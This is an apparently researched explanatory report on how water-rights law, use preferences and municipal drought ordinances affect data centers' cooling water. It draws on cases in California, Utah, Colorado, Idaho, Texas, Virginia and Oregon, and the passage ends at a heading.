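### Imperial County: when the district says no

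The developer Imperial Valley Computer Manufacturing is suing California's Imperial Irrigation District for Colorado River water to cool a 330-megawatt data center near the city of Imperial. The suit, filed in June 2026, seeks 260 million gallons a year, or about 800 acre-feet, according to Suzuki (2026), *Imperial Valley data center developer files lawsuit seeking access to Colorado River*. Fadilpasic (2026), *The Largest Data Center In California Has Been Denied Water For Cooling*, gives a slightly higher figure, 287 million gallons.

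The company wants to combine the water from several farm fields and use it at the data center. It says the district lets farmers do this and has "no rational basis" for refusing an industrial user. Sebastian Rucci, the project's leader, says the data center would have about the same impact as a 160-acre farm. That implies roughly 5 acre-feet an acre, which is plausible for irrigated land in a hot desert.

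Taking delivery of only as much water as a farm would not by itself satisfy a no-injury test. Runoff from the valley's farms drains to the Salton Sea, a shrinking lake, and a data center that evaporated most of its water would send less there. The district might also argue that a farmer can leave a field unplanted in a dry year, while a data center needs cooling every summer. If the company wins, owners of other data centers could ask for farm water on the same terms. If it loses, irrigation districts will be more confident that they can keep water in farming.

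The water suit was still under way on October 12, according to Bot Mutiny's *Imperial County Judge Halts Proposed AI Data Center, Orders Full Environmental Review* (2026). Fong's *Imperial County Superior Court dismisses data center lawsuit* (2026) reports that the county court dismissed a suit by the developer in July for lack of admissible evidence, but that may have been a different case.

On September 9 a judge overturned the county's approval of the project because officials had not required a full environmental review (Suzuki, 2026, *Court overturns approval of Imperial County data center, orders environmental review*). Even if the district has to supply the water, the company can't build until it gets through that review.

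### The Stratos Project: how much did the ranch consume?

The Stratos Project, in Box Elder County, Utah, is a proposed campus of 11 data center clusters with 7.5 gigawatts of its own power generation. O'Leary Digital, the investor Kevin O'Leary's company, is buying ranch land and wants to use the ranch's irrigation water for power generation and other industrial needs. Its first water application drew nearly 4,000 formal protests, according to Western States Water. The company withdrew that application for revision, then filed a second and withdrew it too.

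A third application followed in October 2026 (Banta 2026, *Kevin O'Leary again claims his data center project will send more water*). It involves Bar H Ranch's right to divert up to 1,712 acre-feet a year from the Salt Wells Spring Stream. The earlier applications covered a little more than 1,900 acre-feet. At full size, the campus would divert about 1,215 acre-feet, return 229 and consume 987. The company says it would divert and consume less water than the ranch. It also proposes a 2.5-mile pipeline to carry unused and returned water toward the Great Salt Lake, but concedes it doesn't know how much would reach the lake.

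Under the no-injury rule, the ranch's past consumption matters more than the 1,712 acre-feet on its permit. If the ranch has been consuming at least 987 acre-feet a year, the campus need not take more from the basin than the ranch did. That amount is about 58% of the ranch's maximum diversion, close to the 60% in the farm example. If the ranch often diverted less than its permit allowed, it may have consumed less than 987 acre-feet, which would make the company's request too large.

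Several protesters dispute the company's account. Utah's Division of Wildlife Resources, which is in the same department as the State Engineer's office, wrote that the change appears to enlarge the right. The law firm Earthjustice, representing environmental groups, objected that the change would turn a seasonal farm supply into a year-round industrial one. The Bear River Canal Company, a major right holder in northern Utah, argued that any added consumption would lower the lake further and harm senior users on its tributaries.

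More than 900 protests had arrived by the December 1 deadline, including joint protests signed by thousands of people in total. The State Engineer has to judge them by the criteria in Utah law, so a detailed objection from a downstream water right holder may count for more than hundreds of copied letters. O'Leary Digital will also have to show that it can pay for the project. By October it had raised $20 million and was seeking another $30 million.

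Wilhelmsen told FOX 13 that she will probably hold a hearing and that a decision can take up to 18 months. Either side could then ask a state court to review the decision. Until she approves a change, the right remains an irrigation right.

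## Does the law put households ahead of industry?

Most western states rank household use of water above industrial use in their laws, but this ranking, called a use preference, seldom changes who loses water in a drought. Some preferences only help the state choose among applicants for new rights, while others let a city force the owner of an old right to sell. A preference changes the order of cuts only if the state can apply it during a shortage, and few western states have a preference that works this way.

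In the river example, if a data center has bought 10 units of the farm's 1890 right and the flow is 85 units, the city gets 25 of the 40 units its customers need. The table shows what each kind of preference could do for the city.

| What the preference does | Effect on the city's 25 units | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks applicants for new rights | None | The city's customers, who stay short |
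| Lets the city condemn the data center's right | Rises to 35, but only after a court case | The city, which pays the data center |
| Reorders cuts in an emergency | Could rise to 35 quickly, if the city needs the water for a protected use | The city or the data center, depending on the state |

### What the rankings are for

Domestic and municipal uses headed every list of preferred uses that the law professor Frank Trelease found in a 1955 survey of western states. *Use Preferences for Water* (Beck, 2000) recounts that survey and explains that many of the lists only guide the state when it issues new rights. Arizona, for example, puts domestic and municipal use first, then irrigation and stock watering, then power and mining. If a city and a mine applied for the same unclaimed water, the city would get it. If both already held rights, the one with the older right would get its water first.

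North Dakota's 1963 list of preferred uses applied whenever uses conflicted, but in 1977 the legislature limited it to competing applications. A list limited in this way has little effect in much of the West because users already hold rights to most of the surface water, according to Housel's *When the Rivers Run Dry* (2021), an article on drought and poorer communities.

In many states, a higher-ranked user can also condemn a lower-ranked right, forcing its owner to sell for fair compensation. Some legislatures apparently wanted to let higher-ranked users take the water without paying. According to Beck, western courts generally rejected that reading and officials ignored it, probably because few people would invest in using water they could lose without compensation.

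### The duty to pay in Colorado and Idaho

Article XVI, § 6 of the Colorado Constitution, adopted in 1876, appears to put households first. Among people using water "for the same purpose," whoever used it first has the better right. When a stream cannot supply everyone, domestic users have preference over all others, and farmers over manufacturers. Read literally, the section would let a town with a new right take water from a factory that had used it for a century.

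The Colorado Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Town of Sterling v. Pawnee Ditch Extension Co.* (1908). Sterling had bought the land around the springs that fed a small creek and had started building waterworks. A ditch company that had begun its ditch in 1898 sued to protect its supply. The town argued it could take the water without paying. The court held that a right to use water is property, whatever the use, and that the town had to compensate the owner. The court wrote that it would be "hazardous, to say the least," to start a business that depended on water a town could take for free.

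The ditch company still lost the appeal, because its complaint did not show that it was putting the water to use, but the court allowed it to amend the complaint. For much of the year the company was sending about a third of a cubic foot per second down a ditch built to carry 25, and the court thought most of that water would seep away or evaporate. An owner can therefore demand payment only for water it uses without undue waste.

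The same opinion raises doubt about whether cities qualify for the preference. It describes an earlier case in which "domestic" use in the constitution meant water that a streamside owner took for family and livestock. A utility that pipes water to thousands of homes, offices and factories is using it very differently.

Article XV, section 3 of the Idaho Constitution gives domestic users preference over everyone else in a shortage, and farmers preference over manufacturers, with a special rule for mining districts. But a newer user who relies on the preference is subject to the laws on taking private property, which require payment.

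The Idaho Supreme Court applied that clause in *Montpelier Milling Co. v. City of Montpelier* (1911). A flour mill had used 10 cubic feet per second from Montpelier Creek since 1891 to power its machinery. In 1908 the city opened a waterworks about two miles upstream, and the mill had to stop for part of the day the following winter. The city said its domestic use outranked manufacturing. The court agreed that the city could take the mill's water for homes, but only if it paid. The court upheld $250 in damages and an order requiring the city to let up to 10 cubic feet per second reach the mill.

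Montpelier also relied on its shares in an irrigation company whose rights dated to 1864, well before the mill's. But the company took its water below the mill, and the court held that the city could not move the diversion upstream if that would injure the mill. Developers face the same no-injury rule when they buy farm water for a data center.

A data center with an old right would presumably get the same protection as the flour mill. Idaho still treats a water right as a real property right, much like a right in land, according to the Idaho Department of Water Resources' *Water Right Primer* (2026). A city could condemn the data center's right, but a contested case could easily outlast the drought, so condemnation is more useful for long-term planning than for an immediate shortage.

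It is also unclear where a data center would fall in these rankings. Colorado and Idaho put farming above manufacturing, but a data center does not manufacture anything in the ordinary sense. Courts have interpreted such categories broadly before. Beck describes a 1994 case in which South Dakota's Supreme Court accepted water for a waterfowl marsh as "irrigation" because it helped plants grow.

### Utah leaves out drought

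Utah once gave certain water uses priority during droughts. A statute that Beck quotes put domestic use first "in times of scarcity," followed by agriculture. In 2010 the Utah Legislature passed a more detailed version, section 73-3-21.1 of the state code. If the governor declared an emergency, including one caused by drought, water for drinking, sanitation and firefighting could take precedence over any other right for up to two years.

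Older descriptions of Utah law often cite that section, but the Utah Legislature struck out the preference in 2022. The section now contains a plain rule of seniority, quoted in the Jordan Valley Water Conservancy District's *Water Law Policy 101* (2024), that each user gets its whole supply before any later user has any right.

The Utah Code's chapter *Water Preferences During Emergencies* (2023) replaced the old preference with a much narrower one. The governor can order this preference only when something "other than drought," such as a broken dam or a contaminated source, interrupts water delivery for a short time. The order can last no more than 30 days unless the legislature extends it, and no more than a year in total. Before the State Engineer recommends an order, each supplier that would benefit must explain in writing how it has exhausted other reasonable means of getting water.

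Suppliers named in the order can then take water ahead of other users for drinking, sanitation, firefighting, the welfare of commercial farm animals, and electricity generation, ranked in that sequence. The 2026 Utah Code keeps this ranking. Data center cooling is not on the list, and suppliers may use the water only for the purposes in the order. A data center's own power plant might not qualify either, because the preference for generation applies to electric utilities.

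Under the Utah Code, a supplier that takes someone else's water must pay for the value of the water, crop losses and other foreseeable losses, plus 8% interest. Foreseeable losses include lost operating revenue and damage to equipment, so a town that interrupted a data center's own water right could owe far more than one that interrupted a hay farm's. If the town disputes the amount, it has to prove that the data center's figure is wrong.

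Relying on a 2008 survey, Housel counted only two western states, Utah and Oregon, that apply use preferences during a shortage. Utah's preference no longer covers drought, which leaves Oregon. After the governor declares a drought there, the state can temporarily put rights for human consumption and livestock ahead of older rights for other uses.

### Dow, the farmers and the cities of the Brazos

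Texas regulators tried to protect cities during a drought without making the cities pay, but the courts blocked the attempt. The dispute began in 2009, when the Brazos River fell to 50 cubic feet per second near Dow's chemical complex at Freeport. That was less than half of what Dow's smallest pump needed, according to the Texas Tribune's *In Major Water Case, Win for Ranchers is Loss For Cities*. Dow made a priority call, the first that the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) had received.

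The agency took weeks to respond. It then barred newer users, mostly farmers and ranchers, from taking about 46 billion gallons, but no more water reached Dow's pumps. Cities and power plants with newer rights had kept their water. Dow argued that the law required the agency to cut them off too.

TCEQ instead wrote the exemption into rules it adopted in April 2012, which let its executive director decline to suspend a junior right because of "public health, safety, and welfare concerns." That November, Dow again called for junior rights to be suspended. The river had averaged 264 cubic feet per second over the previous week, far below the gauge's drought threshold of 1,610.

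The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality's *Order suspending water rights on the Brazos River* shows how the agency chose the cutoff date. Dow had four rights, dated from 1929 to 1976, and Texas counts a user's water against its oldest right first. Dow had already used 84,898 acre-feet, and its 1929 right covered only the first 20,000, so it was drawing on a right to 150,000 acre-feet dated February 14, 1942. The agency could therefore suspend rights dated after that day.

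The 845 rights it suspended were mostly for irrigation. Newer rights for municipal use, power generation and certain domestic uses stayed in force. The exemption depended on the use of the water, not the owner of the right. The suspension list includes rights held by the cities of Clifton, Lampasas and Killeen, evidently for uses that were not exempt.

TCEQ's commissioners later attached conditions to the exemption. The exempted users had to report their daily use, show that they had made reasonable efforts to find other water, and explain what they were doing about their long-term supply.

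The Texas Farm Bureau and two individuals sued, and a district judge struck down the rules in 2013. The appeals court agreed in *Texas Commission on Environmental Quality v. Texas Farm Bureau* (2015). The case depended on two parts of section 11.053 of the Texas Water Code. The first allows the agency to suspend rights in a drought "in accordance with the priority of water rights," meaning by date. The second requires the agency to ensure that its orders also serve several other aims, such as preventing waste. Another is to follow the state's ranking of uses "to the greatest extent practicable." That ranking puts domestic and municipal use first, and agriculture and industry together second.

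TCEQ argued that it could not always obey both parts, so the court should defer to its way of balancing them. If it always had to go by seniority, the agency said, it might have to cut off a small community hospital before a recreational fishing pond. Justice Gregory Perkes, writing for the court, found no ambiguity. The legislature had required TCEQ to follow the ranking of uses only as far as practicable, but had put no such limit on the rule of seniority. TCEQ therefore had to pursue its other aims while still following the order of seniority. Perkes added that a court may not depart from a statute's plain meaning just because the policy seems unwise.

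TCEQ also relied on its general duty to protect public health and safety. The court said that the specific statutes TCEQ cited concerned applications for new water rights, and that broad statements of purpose elsewhere in the code could not give the agency a power that the drought statute did not grant.

In February 2016 the Texas Supreme Court declined to hear the case, which left the ruling in place. A TCEQ spokesman told the Texas Tribune that cities without other adequate sources of water could face serious harm to public health.

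#### What the hospital could do

A city or hospital in that position can still ask for an emergency authorization under section 11.139 of the code. Perkes cited this power as evidence that the legislature had provided for urgent needs in another way. The applicant must show an imminent threat to public health and safety and have no feasible alternative. The Texas Water Code's *Emergency Authorizations* limits the permission to 120 days and allows TCEQ to renew it once for up to 60 more.

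The state's *Emergency Authorization* rule lets an emergency authorization cover water that belongs to someone else. A water supplier that takes another user's water this way must pay fair market value for it and cover any damage. The supplier gains no lasting right to the water.

This process protects much less than the 2012 exemption did. TCEQ had spared whole classes of rights at once, without payment, whereas section 11.139 requires each applicant to make its own case. A small town could probably show that its residents needed drinking water, but it would have a harder time justifying water for a data center while a senior user went without.

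### California's exemption for basic needs

California's Water Code sets out broad policies, and the state's emergency rules contain a more practical exemption. Section 106 of the code declares domestic use the highest use of water and irrigation the next highest. Section 106.3, in force since 2013, recognizes everyone's right to safe, clean, affordable and accessible water for drinking, cooking and sanitation, and state agencies must consider that right when they write regulations. But the section does not oblige the state to supply anyone or apply to water for new development. Neither section requires the state to curtail industry before homes.

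The State Water Board's 2021 curtailment rules went further by letting a user under a curtailment order keep diverting up to 55 gallons per person per day for domestic needs if it had no feasible alternative and certified that it met the conditions. The user could petition for more, whatever the age of its right. The rules did not require it to compensate senior users who received less water as a result.

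Colorado's courts would probably call that a taking of property. California's rules relied instead on the state constitution's ban on unreasonable use. If it is unreasonable to irrigate a field while a town has no drinking water, the farmer has no right to that water, and the state owes no compensation for it. This argument could still be challenged in court. Green Nylen and colleagues warn that lawsuits inevitably follow when the board bases curtailments on untested uses of its authority.

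Besides homes, the 2021 exemption covered power plants critical to the electric grid and other uses that a public agency had found critical to public safety or the state's basic infrastructure. The operator of a data center that handles emergency calls might try to qualify under the last category, but ordinary commercial computing probably would not qualify.

The exemption was also temporary because it was in emergency regulations. Such rules last up to one year, though the board can adopt them again if the drought continues.

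### A city's supply or a person's needs?

An exemption for municipal rights protects everyone on the city's pipes, including a data center, while an exemption based on each person's basic needs does not cover the data center. Statutes often obscure this difference by listing "domestic and municipal" use together, as though all city water went to households.

Suppose a town of 50,000 people has one junior water right. Its homes and ordinary businesses use 6 million gallons a day (MGD), and a data center uses 2. A senior user makes a call, and the state orders the town to stop diverting. The table shows how much the town could still take under three rules, assuming its right is large enough. The last column shows what would happen if the data center doubled its use.

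| Rule | Data center uses 2 MGD | Data center uses 4 MGD |
|---|---|---|
| Priority dates, no exemption | 0 | 0 |
| Exemption for municipal rights | 8 | 10 |
| Exemption for 55 gallons per person per day | 2.75 | 2.75 |

Under the municipal exemption, the senior user loses another 2 MGD when the data center grows, but the data center doesn't affect that user's loss under the per-person exemption. The 2.75 MGD is less than half of what the town's other customers normally use, so the town would have to cut them back too. State law would leave most decisions about whose water to cut to the town's own drought rules.

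The town could not properly use the 2.75 MGD for cooling, because the exemption is only for basic needs. If it had a reservoir, it might try to supply the data center from that, but it would then have trouble showing that it had no other water for its residents.

TCEQ's 2012 order on the Brazos exempted municipal use, which Texas's water-rights rules define to include industrial customers of a community's drinking-water system. A data center buying from an exempted city would therefore have kept its water, while one with its own new right to river water for cooling would have lost its supply. Farmers whose rights were older than the city's but newer than Dow's also lost their whole supply.

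Idaho did the reverse in its 2026 curtailment, sparing small domestic uses but not municipal wells. A family with its own small well could keep pumping, but the supply of a family on city water depended on whether the city had older rights or had joined a mitigation plan.

A legislature can separate household use from industrial use. Beck cites a Montana groundwater statute that put domestic and livestock use first and grouped "municipal (other than domestic)" use with industry and agriculture. Under that wording, a data center on city water would have ranked with other industry, behind the homes beside it. Utah gets a similar result by limiting the purposes for which a supplier can take water.

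### Should homes come first?

The main argument for following the dates is that people rely on them when they spend money. A farmer who pays extra for an 1890 right is buying protection against drought, and an exemption for junior cities takes some of that protection away. Regan Beck, a lawyer for the Texas Farm Bureau, told the Texas Tribune that the ruling let people keep property rights "that would otherwise be taken away from them."

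A free exemption also gives cities less reason to prepare. A city that expects the state to spare it may put off buying older rights or building storage, and may be more willing to promise water to a data center. TCEQ's demand for reports on alternative supplies suggests that its commissioners saw the problem. Sparing one junior user also leaves the shortage to others, who on the Brazos were Dow and the irrigators.

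The argument for favoring households is that people cannot put off drinking or flushing toilets until the river rises. A farmer without water may lose a crop, a serious loss but one that money can largely cover. A data center operator may be able to switch to dry cooling or move some computing elsewhere, if it has planned for that.

Strict seniority is also harder on some towns than on others. A rich city can buy senior rights before a drought or pay to condemn them, but a small, poor town with a junior right may be unable to do either. Housel argues that low-income communities will suffer most under the present system and that states should guarantee domestic needs before any other use. He also favors subsidies for city residents, because a family can lose its water over an unpaid bill even when the utility has plenty, however water rights are ranked.

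The investment argument is much stronger against a municipal exemption than against one for basic needs. Dow's Freeport operations use about 100,000 gallons a minute (144 MGD), according to the Texas Tribune. The basic needs of the 50,000 people in the example come to 2.75 MGD, about 2% of that. A senior user could usually absorb a loss of that size, and many investors could plan for it. A municipal exemption, which also covers lawns, factories and data centers, could take several times as much water from the senior user, and the amount would grow whenever the city signed up another large customer.

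Requiring payment answers much of the remaining objection from senior users, but it again raises the problem of towns that can't afford to pay. Utah's emergency law offers interest-free loans of up to $150,000 to users waiting for compensation, but no loans to the town that has to pay them.

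## When a city runs short, which customers are cut first?

Cities usually limit lawn watering first, for every type of customer. Households provide most of the savings, because lawns use much of a household's summer water and very little of a data center's. Limits on industrial uses such as server cooling come later, if at all. Colorado Springs doesn't impose them until the third of its four drought stages, and the restrictions Denver adopted in 2026 included none.

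### How a drought ordinance works

A drought ordinance divides a shortage into stages, each with its own restrictions. *Legislative Findings*, part of Colorado Springs' water code, sets out that city's procedure, which begins when the utility projects that the water it has in storage on April 1 will cover less than a year and a half of demand. Staff then study the snowpack, stream flows, forecasts and the condition of the system. If they find a substantial risk of shortage, they recommend a response to the city council, which can declare a stage by resolution. In an emergency, such as a failed pipeline, the utility's chief executive can declare a stage immediately, but it lapses unless the council later approves it.

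Denver Water, which supplies 1.5 million people in and around Denver, leaves the decision to its Board of Water Commissioners. The table compares the four stages in Denver Water's *Water Shortage* with those in Colorado Springs Utilities' *Water Shortage* (2019). The stages in each row do not match exactly.

| Denver | Colorado Springs |
|---|---|
| Watch: more publicity, and possible limits where contracts allow them | Stage I: more publicity, and limits on irrigating with nonpotable water |
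| Stage 1: mandatory limits, including on outdoor watering | Stage II: lawn watering one or two days a week |
| Stage 2: tighter limits, with some outdoor watering banned | Stage III: no lawn watering; businesses and industry must cut indoor use |
| Stage 3: rationing | Stage IV: almost no outdoor use; businesses and industry cut indoor use by up to 20%; no new connections |

Colorado towns typically aim to cut water use by about 20% in Stage 1, according to *A thirsty summer ahead* (McClure, 2026), an article for the Colorado Municipal League. The article gives a goal of 90% for Stage 3, which presumably refers to outdoor watering, since no town could meet basic indoor needs on a tenth of its normal supply.

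Cities can also add a water surcharge during a shortage. Most grant exceptions, often called variances. In Colorado Springs, a customer can ask for a fixed volume of irrigation water and choose when to use it. Those arrangements end at Stage III, except for heavily used sports fields. Golf courses can follow an approved efficiency plan instead of the Stage II watering schedule.

A first violation in Colorado Springs brings a written warning. After that, a household pays $100 to $1,000 per violation, depending on the rule it broke, and a business pays double. The utility can restrict a repeat offender's flow or disconnect the property.

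### When do the limits reach a cooling system?

In Stage III, Colorado Springs Utilities decides how much businesses and industry must cut their indoor use, based on the severity of the shortage. The ordinance caps the cut at 20% in Stage IV but sets no cap in Stage III. For a data center that uses 2 million gallons a day, a 20% cut would be 400,000 gallons a day.

The ordinance sets no general limit on indoor use at home. It does require thermostats to stay at 78°F or higher where cooling uses water, but only when the cooling is for people's comfort, so the rule wouldn't apply to servers. In a severe drought, then, a data center would have to cut its indoor use, while households, which would already have stopped watering their lawns, could keep showering as usual.

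It's unclear whether a cooling tower on a roof or beside a building counts as indoor use. If it doesn't, Stage IV's ban on "all outside use of water" could cut off the tower's water completely. The city would more likely treat the tower as part of the building's industrial use, but a data center operator would want the city to confirm that in writing.

Some other plans also leave cooling unaffected at their second stage. In July 2026 Castle Rock, a town south of Denver, moved to Stage 2, which limits lawn watering to two days a week and has restaurants serve water only on request (Melito, 2026, *'Time to take an extra step'*).

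### A 10% cut from outdoor limits alone

The town of 50,000 people in the earlier example uses 8 MGD, including 2 MGD at a data center. Suppose that in summer its homes use 4 MGD, half of it on lawns, which is roughly the share for Denver Water's residential customers (Booth 2026, *Denver Water’s 1.5 million customers are falling way short of drought-cutting goals*). Other customers use the remaining 2 MGD, mostly indoors.

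The town needs to save 10%, or 800,000 gallons a day. It does so by limiting sprinklers, which cuts every group's outdoor use by a third. The table shows the results in gallons a day.

| Customers | Total use | Outdoor use | Saved by outdoor limits | Share of the saving | Saved if each group cut total use by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homes | 4,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 667,000 | 83% | 400,000 |
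| Other customers | 2,000,000 | 370,000 | 123,000 | 15% | 200,000 |
| Data center | 2,000,000 | 30,000 | 10,000 | 1% | 200,000 |

Homes use half of the town's water, and under the outdoor limits they give up a sixth of their normal supply, which provides 83% of the saving. The data center uses a quarter of the water but gives up only half a percent of its normal supply, about 1% of the saving. If every group had to cut its total use by 10% instead, the data center would save 20 times as much.

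Limits on outdoor watering would save almost nothing in December, when few people water, so a town that was still short would have to cut indoor use.

### Denver's Stage 1 drought

Denver Water's board declared a Stage 1 drought on March 25, 2026. Its reservoirs were 80% full, and snowpack in the South Platte basin was at a 40-year low for the date, according to Denver Water's *Board Resolution (#002-2026) for Stage 1 Drought Declaration* (2026). The Colorado Sun (2026) reported that staff had warned the reservoirs would fall to 57% by 2027 without restrictions. The board set a goal of cutting total water use by 20% through April 2027 and told everyone who receives its water to take part.

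The goal covered data centers, but the restrictions barely affected them. The resolution limited grass watering to two days a week and banned it from 10 a.m. to 6 p.m. Companies could wash fleet vehicles only once a week. Hotels could change the sheets of guests on longer stays only every four days, unless a guest asked. The resolution did not limit cooling or any other industrial process. Denver Water was stricter with customers on fixed-amount contracts, cutting their deliveries by 20% where the contract allowed it.

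Data centers were still "expected" to use 20% less water, like all other customers, according to Westword's *Data centers, golf courses and fountains*. The main pressure on them to cut back was a surcharge that began with May's water use. It applies to each customer's monthly use above its own winter average. The first 15,000 gallons above that average cost an extra $1.10 per 1,000 gallons, and anything beyond that costs an extra $2.20 per 1,000 gallons.

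A data center that used the same amount of water all year would pay no surcharge. One that used 200,000 gallons a day in winter and 235,000 in July would pay a surcharge of about $2,400 for July, probably too little to make a large operator change its cooling system. The 20% goal is also hard to apply to a new data center, which has no past use to cut from.

#### How much could data centers have saved?

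Denver Water's service area has about 15 data centers, and most use around 10,000 gallons a day, according to Westword. But a campus CoreSite is building in the Elyria-Swansea neighborhood is expected to use about 235,000 gallons a day. That is as much as nearly 1,200 single-family homes, at the 200 gallons a day per home that Tingley (2026) reports.

Even so, Tingley found that data centers use less than 1% of the 180 million gallons that Denver Water's customers use each day. Shutting them all off would save less than 1.8 million gallons a day, while a 20% cut in total use would save 36 million. Denver could not have met its goal without large savings from other customers.

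The two-day watering limit did not produce the savings Denver Water wanted. Customers had saved only about 2% by July. Savings had reached about 7% by late August, when the reservoirs were 72% full instead of the usual 90% or more (Booth, 2026, *Denver Water approves Oct. 1 ban on lawn watering, threatening fines*). The weather was extremely hot and dry, and many people watered more on their allowed days (Best, 2026, *Lawn Watering Ends in Denver on October 1*).

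Outdoor limits seem to have worked better in neighboring Aurora, where residents cut outdoor use by 32.75% over the summer, according to The Denver Focal's *Aurora Residents Cut Water Use by Nearly a Third* (2026). Denver's 7% covers all water use, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Outdoor irrigation is about 40% of Aurora's annual demand, so the same percentage cut over a full year would save about 13% of the total.

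#### The October ban

On August 26, Denver Water's board banned lawn watering and all spray irrigation starting October 1. The new penalty for a first violation is $500 for a household and $1,000 for a commercial or industrial customer, according to Denver Water's *Lawn watering ends Oct. 1. Turn off spray irrigation*. After a third violation, the utility also suspends service. Losing its water would threaten a data center much more than a $2,000 charge would, but if its sprinklers have their own account, a suspension might stop only the sprinklers.

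Some large lawns were exempt from the ban at first. Parks departments and other big irrigators had agreed to water budgets, which required the 20% saving but let them ignore the two-day schedule. Denver Water honored those agreements until October 31, although it asked these customers to water only where health and safety required it.

By October 19 the reservoirs were 66% full, compared with an average of 89% for that date, according to Cherry Creek Valley Water's *Stage 1 Drought Declaration*. Denver Water said in its October guidance that it still had no near-term plans to move to Stage 2. Sprinklers must stay off in the spring of 2027 unless the board decides otherwise.

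### The data center's lawn

In early September, a Denver resident posted a video of sprinklers running outside a new data center, where they had already left puddles. The resident complained that neighbors couldn't water their lawns until the next summer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Denver data center continuously waters its lawn*.

The October ban had not yet begun. Until September 30, households could water grass on two assigned days a week, and commercial properties could on Tuesdays and Fridays. The resident also complained that they couldn't water tomatoes, but Denver allowed people to water vegetables by hand on any day, outside the hottest hours. The video appeared on a Wednesday, though nobody had established when the resident filmed it.

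It was also unclear whether the sprinklers were using recycled water. Denver Water did not cut deliveries of recycled water, because it comes mainly from treated wastewater and may be more plentiful than other supplies in a drought. Customers who used it could irrigate on any day. If the data center was using drinking water on a day other than Tuesday or Friday, it was probably breaking the rules, unless it had a water budget or a variance. The puddles might also have broken Denver Water's separate ban on wasting water.

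A new data center in Denver does not necessarily use recycled water. CoreSite's campus could have used it for its operations, which would have removed the campus's demand for drinking water. Denver Water's spokesman said the company decided not to pay for the pipes (Cole, *As Drought Deepens, Colorado Still Has No Rules*).

### Virginia treats data centers like everyone else

Virginia faced a similar dispute during its driest conditions since 2002. According to Henrico Citizen's *Amid statewide drought conditions, data centers face same restrictions*, state and local officials said in June 2026 that drought restrictions treated data centers the same as other commercial, industrial and residential customers. This included Loudoun and Fairfax counties, which together have more than 200 data centers.

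The state declares a drought watch, warning or emergency, and restrictions are mandatory only in an emergency. They cover nonessential uses such as irrigation, washing pavement and filling pools. Bentley Chan, who runs Henrico County's utilities, said the rules would also affect industrial customers, because they irrigate and do extra cleaning too. A data center could comply, though, by turning off its sprinklers, without changing its cooling.

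When Richmond and Henrico County asked customers to conserve water that summer, the influencer Molly Bish objected that their announcement had no plan for data centers. "What daily caps do they have for water usage?" she asked in a video quoted in Henrico Citizen's *Richmond and Henrico leaders urge water conservation*. Officials replied that the request also applied to data centers, but this did not really answer her question, because a request to conserve does not set a daily cap.

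Chan had a better argument for equal treatment. Only one of Henrico's 11 data centers was among the county's ten largest water users, and apartment complexes and hospitals used the most. Axios' *Drought puts new focus on data centers' water use* (2026) reports his comment that food, drink and pharmaceutical producers also used more than data centers. A rule that singled out data centers would not have covered most of the county's largest users.

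This may change in places that expect a very large data center. The utility serving the Roanoke area has no data centers yet and is considering updating its policies once one is built. A Google site there is expected to start taking water in 2028 and is authorized to take up to 8 million gallons a day.

### Why do cities start with lawns?

One reason is that a household can turn off its sprinklers the same day, but a data center built around evaporative cooling could take months to switch to another cooling method. If it lost much of its water before then, it might have to shut down servers.

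Denver Water's staff told the board that they wanted to preserve water for "health, safety, and economic vitality" and to protect people's landscapes, according to the utility's *Board Resolution for Stage 1 Drought Declaration* (2026). The restrictions reflect those aims. The utility kept the price of essential indoor use unchanged and let commercial power-washing companies work on any day because their business depends on water.

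Outdoor limits are also easier to enforce, because inspectors and neighbors can see a sprinkler from the street. The Colorado Springs ordinance gives inspectors access only to the exterior of a property. To enforce a limit on cooling, a utility would need meter readings and a fair estimate of what the customer would normally have used.

Lawn limits also save water that, unlike shower water, mostly does not return to the water system. Limits on evaporative cooling do too, so a city that wanted to reduce consumptive use would have reason to limit cooling before showers.

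Residents object that they give up water while a data center uses what they save. If every home in Denver used 200 gallons a day and cut that by 20%, offsetting the 235,000 gallons a day that CoreSite's campus is expected to use would take the savings of nearly 5,900 homes. Denver's city council has paused new data centers for a year, but the pause does not cut off existing ones.

In Denver, data centers use so little of the total water that the objection is more about fairness than volume. In the town of 50,000, one data center uses a quarter of the water, so a 10% cut in its use would spare households a substantial part of the reduction. A city could still start by cutting lawn watering, which saves water fastest, and set a separate target for its largest indoor users at the same time.

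### Who sets the order in Portland and California?

Some codes don't set an order of cuts in advance. The *Water Curtailment Policy* of the City of Portland, Oregon, lets an administrator require all water users to cut back when there is a shortage or an emergency threatens the supply. The administrator must first consult the mayor and the commissioner in charge, and must consider public health and safety, equity, economic conditions, the water system's finances and operations, and its contracts with wholesale customers.

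Equity might justify a larger cut for a data center, while the local economy and the utility's revenue might justify sparing it. The code doesn't rank these factors, so neither households nor data centers can tell from it who would be cut first.

Under sections 350 to 359 of the California Water Code, a water supplier's governing body can declare a water shortage emergency when the supplier can't meet ordinary demand without leaving too little for drinking, sanitation and firefighting. The governing body normally has to hold a public hearing first, with at least seven days' notice, but it can skip the hearing after a sudden failure such as a broken dam or pipeline. In *Swanson v. Marin Municipal Water District* (1976), a California appeals court held that a supplier can also act on a threatened shortage.

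The supplier must then adopt restrictions that conserve water for the greatest public benefit, with particular regard to domestic use, sanitation and fire protection. Section 354 lets it set aside what it thinks those uses need and then rank the others. Suppose the supply in the town of 50,000 falls from 8 MGD to 5. The supplier might reserve 2 MGD for indoor use in homes and 0.5 for sanitation in other buildings and firefighting. That would leave 2.5 MGD for uses that normally take 5.5: 2 for lawns, 2 for the data center and 1.5 for everything else.

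The supplier could put the data center last, or it could put the data center ahead of lawns, because the law requires no particular order among the remaining uses. Section 354 also doesn't say whether "domestic use" includes watering a garden. Households can therefore count on some priority for basic needs, but not on getting water for their lawns before a data center does.

Section 354 also bars discrimination among customers who use water for the same purpose, so a supplier could not cut off one data center and spare another just like it. A data center might argue that its cooling towers serve the same purpose as an office building's, and that the supplier must treat the two alike. The supplier could answer that cooling servers and cooling people are different purposes. A court can overturn the supplier's restrictions if they are fraudulent, arbitrary or capricious, so written reasons for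 the distinction would help the supplier.

During the emergency, the supplier can refuse new connections and disconnect customers who willfully break the rules. Under section 357, its restrictions also override state laws that entitle each customer to a specific or proportionate amount of water, although a utility regulated by the California Public Utilities Commission needs the commission's approval first. A data center in California therefore could not use such a law to insist on the same percentage cut as its neighbors, though it might be able to make that argument in Texas.

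## Must a Texas city ration homes and industry equally?

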